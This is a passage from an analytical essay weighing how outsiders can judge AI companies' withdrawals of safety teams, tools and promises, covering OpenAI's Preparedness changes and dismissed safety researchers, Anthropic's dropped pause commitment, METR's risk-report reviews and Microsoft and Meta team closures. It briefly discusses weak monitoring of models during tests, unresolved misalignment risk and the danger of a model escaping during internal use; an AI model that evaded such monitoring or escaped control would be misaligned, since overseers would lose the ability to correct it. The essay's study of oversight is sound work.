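A central team can also assess the combined risk. Suppose a company will not release a model if the chance of a serious accident is above 5%, and three specialists each estimate a 4% chance in their own subject. Each would approve the model. But if the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Somebody has to calculate that combined risk and have the authority to act on it. Real estimates are much less exact, but the same problem arises whenever a company judges each risk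 separately.

All the subject leaders report to Jain, so she could put together the whole picture even if, as TNW states, no single team has it. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, and she reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. She therefore has less time for catastrophic risks than a full-time head of Preparedness would have, and less independence than she would have if safety were outside the research organisation.

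A central team does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. Two OpenAI employees told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports this from a letter by House Democrats that cited the New York Times. By every account, Preparedness still existed then. If the story is accurate, OpenAI already had staff who could spot the problem but lacked the power to slow the tests, and moving specialists closer to the developers would not give them that power.

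OpenAI also reportedly called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. Streamlining and integration can go together, but a company that wanted more safety expertise inside its model teams would keep at least as many specialists as before, while one that mainly wanted to look lean would let the number fall. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job in July. The number of people doing preparedness work a year later would be more informative, but OpenAI hasn't promised to publish it.

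### The slowdown in August

In early August 2026, days after the reported disbanding, OpenAI slowed work on the model whose hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. The framework exists to produce decisions like this, and because this one delayed OpenAI's own work, it is better evidence of commitment than Brockman's statement about integration.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the new arrangement, though. Tests of a model's hacking abilities take time to design and run, so staff may well have begun them while Scandinaro still led Preparedness. The slowdown shows that OpenAI's process could still stop a model in the first week of August, but not whether the process will work as well after a year without a separate head.

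Later events are more useful for that purpose. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn over safety concerns, and by late October it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. These decisions came months after the reorganisation and must have slowed the company down. Anyone who took the August report as proof that OpenAI would no longer stop for safety reasons should have changed their mind by then.

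A company that cared mainly about its reputation might also have paused that autumn. Members of Congress were writing to OpenAI about the attack, and another attack just before a sale of shares would have been very damaging. The twenty Democrats who signed the letter asked OpenAI to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place, presumably because the company could end it whenever it liked.

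### The dismissals in October

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On October 9 it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not identify the information, and told Fortune only that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several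 violations.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said the company had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

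OpenAI also reportedly checked the three researchers' phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Constantin reports this, along with the researchers' reply that they never gave anyone outside the company confidential information. Disappearing messages might have hidden a leak, but many people who work on sensitive subjects use them out of habit. The dispute is harder to resolve because nobody can check the deleted messages.

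The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. OpenAI could show who was right by publishing the relevant policies and when they took effect, probably without revealing any of the information at issue.

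Based on what is public, the dismissals are moderate evidence against OpenAI. Even a careful company has to fire people who leak secrets, and a company that studies dangerous abilities has good reason to keep some things secret. Korbak had also posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, and no reporting connects his post with his dismissal. But if OpenAI wanted its staff to keep working with outside investigators, it had a strong reason to explain which conduct had led to the dismissals, and it left its remaining employees to guess. The researchers had an interest in presenting themselves well, but they made specific claims that OpenAI could have rebutted.

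This uncertainty matters more if OpenAI relies on specialists spread across its teams, because safety then depends on individual employees raising objections, often with their own managers and sometimes with outside experts. If these employees fear for their jobs, the company loses the early warnings that placing them near the developers was supposed to provide.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext for giving METR less access. In September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Whether OpenAI keeps that promise will be better evidence about the dismissals than either side's statements. If METR's staff can work inside the company and publish what they find, OpenAI probably objected to how these three people handled information, not to outside scrutiny. The House Democrats asked for OpenAI's explanation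 of the firings by November 13.

### How many pieces of evidence?

Since October 2024, OpenAI has closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, merged safety with research and reorganized Preparedness. Suppose an outsider starts at a 40% chance that OpenAI's commitment to safety is low and gives each change a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the invented figures used earlier for a single withdrawal. Counting the four changes as independent evidence would raise that chance to 77%.

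The last two changes were probably not independent. They came within weeks of each other, and Brockman's argument for integration applies to both. If they were parts of one decision, they count as one piece of evidence, which leaves only three in total, and the chance is 69%.

The ratio of 1.5 may be too high as well. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described departures from OpenAI's commercial side as well as its safety and alignment teams, and TNW cited a count of twelve executive departures that year. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, after Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests". A company that reorganises constantly will reorganise its safety teams too, whether or not it cares about safety. If the ratio for each change is only 1.1, three changes raise the chance from 40% to just 47%. The outsider's answer therefore depends more on how unusual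 each change was than on whether there were three or four.

News coverage can distort a count of OpenAI's safety changes, because a company gets more attention for closing a safety team than for starting one. In September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI created Mission Alignment and announced that Altman was no longer on the board's safety committee. In February 2026, it hired a new head of Preparedness from a competitor. These changes partly offset the closures.

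The merger with research deserves more weight than the closures because it affects every safety objection that has to pass through an executive who is also responsible for research, while closing a team of seven affects only the work those people did. OpenAI has chosen this arrangement twice, so it is probably not just a side effect of one busy summer.

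## Anthropic's promise to pause, changed in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The promise was a rule about the company's own future behaviour, and nobody lost a product or a job the day it was removed, so outsiders can judge the change only by its wording, Anthropic's reasons and what the company did afterwards.

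### How the original promise worked

The framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level, an idea it borrowed from biosafety rules for laboratories. Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to improve its security enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model. Before Anthropic could release it, experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

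If these safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

A pause has to begin before a model becomes dangerous, so Anthropic planned to test early. It would test a model every time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of computing power, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, where it would fail before reaching the dangerous level.

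If a model failed a test and the next level's safeguards weren't in place, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, training could continue, but only after Anthropic wrote a better test and updated the policy. If the danger was real, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already exceeded the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

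The promise was never as firm as a contract, because Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval. It only had to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust first, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic also foresaw loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

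### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

The table compares the 2023 text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February.

| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help to justify going ahead, but the board and the Trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |
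| Finances | Plan them to support a pause | No such clause |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Anthropic must meet them | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic can't promise to follow alone |
| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of the reporting | None required | Required if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions |
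| Changing the policy | Board approval after consulting the Trust | The same |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and said it would maintain or improve its level 3 protections. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals, but they are "not hard commitments". The new policy also forbids contracts that stop employees from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's exit agreements once did.

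Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic will match them before continuing. Neither applies in a close race against a rival without strong safeguards, which is when the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The company considered such a race likely enough to prepare for.

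Anthropic had already loosened parts of the original policy. In 2024 it doubled the longest interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold safety margin because it couldn't measure the margin reliably. In May 2025, the same month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, until Anthropic ended that commitment in February 2026.

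### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The argument has force because the total risk depends on every developer, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models became this capable, but that policymakers had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.

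Anthropic also said it could no longer tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. More thorough laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

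Cotra (2026), writing from outside the company, described the same difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which said there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. This supports the performance reading, since a rule that depends on a measurement works badly when nobody can make it. But uncertainty doesn't by itself justify removing the rule, because Anthropic could have continued to install the safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases, as it said it had done.

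That might have become impossible at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from the national security community. If Anthropic had adopted such a standard and kept its promise, it might have had to pause for years. It could have avoided this by setting easy requirements for future models and announcing that it had met them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This is evidence against the reputation reading, because easy requirements would have attracted far less criticism than dropping the promise.

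### Did the promise ever constrain Anthropic?

A natural objection is that a promise was never a constraint if the company abandons it as soon as keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic's account gives this objection some support. The company said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", meaning before the most demanding requirements applied. The insider exemption of May 2025 also fits the objection, although Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

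But the objection goes too far. Anthropic developed filters against chemical and biological weapons requests to comply with level 3, and it says the policy made that work a requirement for launching new models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. The promise seems to have constrained Anthropic for as long as it could comply at what the company called a reasonable cost. But a pause promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before anyone could see whether it would hold.

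Some defenders think an honest revision is better than a rule Anthropic would have quietly broken. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, agreed on balance. A regulator is worse off relying on a promise the company doesn't intend to keep than knowing there is no promise. GovAI also valued the new reports and roadmap, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

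But Anthropic had more options than keeping an impossible rule or removing it. For example, it could have promised to pause for three months whenever its safeguards fell behind, and then to explain publicly whether it would continue. A limited pause would have set Anthropic back far less than waiting for a security standard that no company can meet, and outsiders could still have checked whether it kept its word. The company did not discuss this kind of compromise when it explained the change, so the priority reading is partly true as well. Anthropic put staying among the leading developers ahead of an unconditional guarantee, and said so fairly openly.

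### What California law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

A company therefore can't legally keep a strict framework on its website and ignore it. But the law lets the company decide what the framework says, so the company can replace it with a weaker one and explain why, without the state's approval. The law may even discourage firm promises, because a company can now be fined for breaking one but risks very little by stating a vague aspiration.

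SB 53 may not apply directly to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Outsiders who want to know which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce need to read that framework as well.

### METR's reviews

When Anthropic dropped the pause promise, it introduced risk reports. In the one published in August, *Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In METR's October review of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called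 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That reason for reassurance will no longer apply once models become more capable, which is when the 2023 promise was meant to take effect. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

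The review is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had the right to veto it or remove any part, but allowed the criticism to appear without redactions. However, the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement supports Anthropic's claim that thresholds are hard to apply. It also shows that it matters a lot who makes the judgement, since METR's opinion did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

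Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold that required safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic would probably have had to show that those safeguards were ready or stop training. The old promise might therefore have begun to constrain Anthropic about nine months after the company dropped it.

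### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

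Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that train and run its models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

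Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping the research that makes models better.

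The 14-day wait may matter more, provided Anthropic keeps applying it as progress speeds up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models both this wait and the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Estimated by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
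| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI automates AI research fully, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The effect is modest because Anthropic's researchers can continue with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

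The forecasts also don't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If 100 engineers spend six weeks fixing the company's security or training methods, the next model could be safer even if its release is delayed by only a few days. Outsiders will need to see what those engineers produce before they can credit the company.

### How much the restraint cost

The delay is weaker as a costly signal than it may look. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion, so a fall in the share price eleven days later could not reduce that sum. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the price rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is limited evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do serious damage.

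The release pause probably costs more, since a company earns less from a model it can't sell to everyone. It is also closer to the old rule, because it lasts until the safeguards improve. But it deals with misuse by customers, while the 2023 policy also covered the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft or the model's escape during internal use.

OpenAI also slowed work on a model in August, and Cotra noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents. If most leading companies slow down under the same pressure, an outsider learns less about Anthropic in particular from its slowdown.

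Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI risk but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. That is a hard test, because Anthropic needs money to stay among the leading developers and thinks it can do more good from there. Still, the company delayed a training run and not the sale, which is some evidence that it considered the training run easier to postpone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, looks at Anthropic's longer record and finds that it sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

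### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic's conduct since February makes up for part of the lost promise. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it did pause. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. Someone who expected Anthropic to stop caring about safety once the rule was gone should have become more optimistic by December.

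A voluntary pause can't fully replace the rule, though, because a company will tend to pause only when doing so won't hurt its business much. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards fall behind four times in the next few years, and a pause would do the company little harm in two of those cases but be ruinous in the other two. The old rule called for four pauses. If Anthropic decides each time, it may pause only twice, and outsiders will see two responsible decisions without learning about the times it carried on.

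The old rule also let other people check whether Anthropic was keeping its promise. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic kept training without the required safeguards, an employee or an evaluator could point out that the company had broken its word. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He may well mean it, but nobody else can tell when that condition has been met, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

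Anthropic could restore much of what it gave up without promising to pause alone forever. Before the delayed training run begins in January, it could publish the security and alignment results that the run requires and let METR check whether it has achieved them. If the run then starts on schedule without them, outsiders will know that the delay only changed the start date.

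## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, the company gave a reason that was true or close to it. OpenAI's detector was inaccurate, Meta's systems did remove innocent posts, and nobody has a settled way to measure the thresholds in Anthropic's old policy. Companies can usually find a true reason, so having one doesn't distinguish an honest withdrawal from a neglectful one. The cases differ more in what else the company did.

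| Case | Stated reason | Known at launch? | Evidence from the company | Advance notice | Replacement and delay | Staff testimony | Later legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text detector, 2023 | Low accuracy | Yes | Error rates from launch, nothing newer | None | Text watermark after 38 months | None known | EU marking rule, 2026 |
| OpenAI's text watermark, held back from 2023 | Easy to evade, stigma, other formats first | Never launched | None for the original method | None, confirmed after a press report | Newer watermark after about 3 years | Anonymous | EU marking rule, 2026 |
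| Google's Perspective, 2026 | Less demand, new mission | No | None on demand | Almost a year | None | None known | None |
| Meta's automated detection, 2025 | Too many wrongful removals | Unclear | Regular figures on mistakes and harmful content | None known | User reports, at once | None known | None to restore it |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024 | More emphasis on testing current models | Unclear | None on computing power | None | Staff moved to other teams, at once | Named and anonymous critics | None |
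| OpenAI's later team changes, 2024–2026 | Closer ties to model development | Unclear | None on staff numbers | Little or none | Work moved to other staff, at once | Mixed | None on team structure |
| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | Rivals would continue, thresholds hard to measure | Rivals yes, measurement less so | Both texts, an explanation, later risk reports | None known | Reports and public goals, at once | Karnofsky, in favour | California's SB 53, already in force |

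The length of the notice is a poor guide to why a company withdrew a tool. Google gave users the most notice and also admitted most openly that its priorities had changed. OpenAI gave users of its detector no notice, though poor performance is a better explanation for that withdrawal than for any of the others. A long notice period is a sign that a company cares about the people who depend on its tool, whatever its reason for withdrawing it.

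A quick replacement isn't necessarily a good sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic immediately replaced teams and promises, and Meta could fall back on user reports just as quickly. OpenAI took years to follow its detector and first watermark with a new one, and Google hasn't named a successor to Perspective. Reassigning people is much quicker than building a watermark. It is also much harder to check, because outsiders can run text through a detector but can't tell whether a biologist who has joined a product team still has time to study catastrophic risks.

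### Which clues separate the readings

The most useful clue is whether a company delivers the resources it promised. The priority reading is a claim about money, staff and authority, so counting chips or employees is a direct way to test it. This clue can also appear before the withdrawal. OpenAI was turning down Superalignment's requests for chips while the team still existed, so anyone who had seen the team's allocation could have predicted trouble. But the count is useful only if the company's promise was clear.

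The cases also differ in whether the company set a date for a replacement. A company that dropped a tool only because it worked badly still wants the job done, so it should be more willing to name a date than one that has lost interest. Only Anthropic set a timetable for what it offered instead, a risk report every three to six months, and METR had reviewed two sections of one report by early November. Those reports inform outsiders, but they don't slow anything down as a pause would.

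Technical difficulty is a weaker excuse for not replacing a withdrawn tool once competitors have a similar one. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI generated text* reports that Claude's text watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID. So as of 2026, a company that wants to mark its text doesn't have to invent a method.

Published test results rank third. They can show that a tool worked badly, which supports the performance reading, but they can't rule out the other two. Meta's figures on wrongful removals, for example, fit all three readings. The advantage of a test over a former employee's memory of a conversation is that other people can repeat it, as several universities did with OpenAI's detector.

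Testimony is more credible when the speaker gave something up to provide it, as Leike and Kokotajlo did. It may be the best evidence available about a team, since there is no product to test. But people usually join a safety team because they think its subject is urgent, so they may consider almost any budget too small. Testimony could also become scarcer. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say their firing will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, outsiders should infer even less from the silence of OpenAI's employees.

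The wording of the notice comes last because a company can easily write whatever suits it. The wording is more useful when outsiders can compare it with what the company says later. Months after its notice, for instance, OpenAI gave a fuller reason for withdrawing its detector. It also widened its promise of computing power for superintelligence alignment to cover safety work in general. These changes are evidence about how OpenAI presents itself, though each statement alone reveals little.

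The most useful evidence is also the rarest. Outsiders have some kind of official wording in all seven cases, but only Superalignment came with a numerical promise of resources, and even then nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the amount promised.

### Where the clues mislead

A true reason may not explain why a company acted when it did. OpenAI already knew at launch that its detector was inaccurate, so the inaccuracy doesn't explain why it withdrew the tool when it did. Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't explain its timing either, since it already had competitors in 2023. Its statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, comes closer because the company cited "heightened competition", which implies that something had changed since 2023. Anthropic could support that claim by estimating how far behind its rivals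 were in each year.

Outsiders can also read too much into the timing of a withdrawal. AI companies have an awkward hearing, lawsuit or product launch most weeks, so almost any withdrawal will fall close to one.

A team's name can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate the significance of its closure. Mission Alignment sounded like a technical research group, so its closure looked worse than it was. When a company closes one team but keeps another with a similar name, outsiders may underestimate the loss because they assume the remaining team does the same work. Microsoft and Meta both closed teams in 2023 whose names could cause this confusion.

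### Two team closures from 2023

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft eliminated the rest on March 6, 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules for its AI projects. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the Ethics and Society team had helped product designers apply those rules. A former employee said designers would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

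Microsoft said that over the past six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice. That can be true even if the number fell sharply in the sixth year. Microsoft did not explain in the statement why it no longer needed this team.

Platformer obtained better evidence, a recording of a meeting after the October cuts. In it John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere. When asked whether the team would disappear, he said it was "evolving", with more of the work being done inside product teams, but about five months later the team no longer existed.

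The recording strongly supports the priority reading. It is also a reason to be cautious about the argument OpenAI's president made for reorganising Preparedness, that safety specialists work better close to the people who build the models. Microsoft made that argument about a team it then closed. OpenAI won't necessarily do the same, but this is a good reason to count its safety specialists again after a year.

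The team might not have had influence even if Microsoft had kept it. Its staff had warned that the company's image generator could copy living artists and suggested blocking the artists' names in prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while the company said it had changed the tool in response to their concerns. An outsider could not have learned about this dispute by checking whether the team still existed.

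Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), citing The Information, reported that most members moved to generative AI and the others to AI infrastructure, as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, a Meta spokesman said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the former members would keep supporting such work across the company.

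Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that several explanations could be true at once. Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue, or it might have spread the members around so they could continue their work closer to the engineers. The former members would spend their time differently under each explanation, but Meta hasn't published how they spent it.

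Meta had given a similar assurance the year before. In September 2022 it broke up its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics experts who helped product teams anticipate problems. It said it remained committed to the team's objectives and would reassign most of the members, though it didn't guarantee all of them new jobs, according to Fortune's *Meta axes responsible innovation team* (2022). The two teams were separate, though easily confused, and Meta closed both within 14 months.

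Meta's case is weaker evidence than Microsoft's because no recording or count of the remaining work is public. Without Platformer's recording, the Microsoft closure would look about as ambiguous as Meta's. Both companies moved people towards the products they were racing to sell, so the pattern is not unique to OpenAI.

### How often companies keep their promises

A broken promise is more informative if companies usually keep theirs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figures, with scores for all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company ran outside tests of its models or offered rewards for reporting security flaws. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents up to the end of 2024 contained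 enough evidence that it had met it, and zero otherwise.

Two researchers independently assigned each of the 480 scores and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole group discussed the rest. The two researchers often disagreed partly because the commitments are vague, since it isn't obvious what would count as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53.3%, and the lowest was 13.3%, for Apple, which signed a year later than most. All four companies in the seven cases scored above average. OpenAI had the highest score of any company at 83.3%, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%. These scores fit the suspicion that companies that do more about safety, or at least publish more about it, also have more to withdraw.

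The true rate of kept promises could be higher than the 53% score, because a company could do what it promised without publishing proof, and only the commitment on public reporting required publication. It could also be lower, because the scoring was generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

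Provenance had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, but half the companies met its main requirements automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the four provenance indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

OpenAI got full marks for provenance even though it had not released its finished text watermark, because the commitment covers only audio and visual content. A regulator who relied on the score would have missed OpenAI's decision to withhold the text watermark, the decision that mattered most to teachers.

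Companies did much worse on a promise to empower their trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team four months after signing the commitment, and OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team ten months after signing. Neither was a trust and safety team in the usual sense of a group that deals with abuse by users, so the closures didn't clearly break the promise. But they show that such a vague promise gives a team little protection.

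The study counted only published proof, and a watermark is much easier to show to the public than a team's authority, so the study can't establish that companies keep promises about their products and neglect promises about their own organisation. Nearly half of all the scores were zero, which suggests that one promise without proof of fulfilment barely distinguishes a company from its peers.

The study also measured each company only once. A company that kept a promise in 2023 and abandoned it before the end of 2024 could get the same zero as a company that never started. Scoring the same companies every year would show how often they abandon promises they had been keeping. That would be a better base rate for judging a withdrawal.

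### How far to trust the comparison

Seven cases are too few to establish general rules, and they are not fully independent. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment and withdrew its detector, and its text watermark was ready by about then. Three of the seven cases therefore partly reflect what one group of executives was thinking that summer, and may not be typical if those executives were unusual.

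Journalists write more about a company when its former staff are willing to talk, so cases with testimony are more likely to become well known. Testimony may therefore seem more common, and more critical, than it is across all withdrawals. The closures at Microsoft and Meta each became public through a single outlet.

The ranking of clues is based on how hard each one would be to fake. Nobody has tested it against the companies' real motives, because those are mostly unknown. The Microsoft case allows one small check, since the recording revealed what an executive had said in private. The fall from 30 people to seven was a better guide to those remarks than the company's public statement, which was misleading. Court documents may allow more such checks, but lawsuits tend to arise from withdrawals that went badly, so those cases will be a biased sample too.

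### What an informative notice would contain

A company could make most of this detective work unnecessary by writing a better notice. To judge a withdrawal, an outsider would need:

- **The exact change.** The notice should quote the old promise or name the version of the tool, and give the date it ends.
- **The reason and its history.** The company should state when it first knew of the problem and what has changed since.
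- **Current test results.** These should come from the same test the company used at launch, with the false positive rate and the share of cases caught.
- **Resources before and after.** For a team, this means the number of people doing the work and who is now responsible for it. A percentage should come with the total it refers to.
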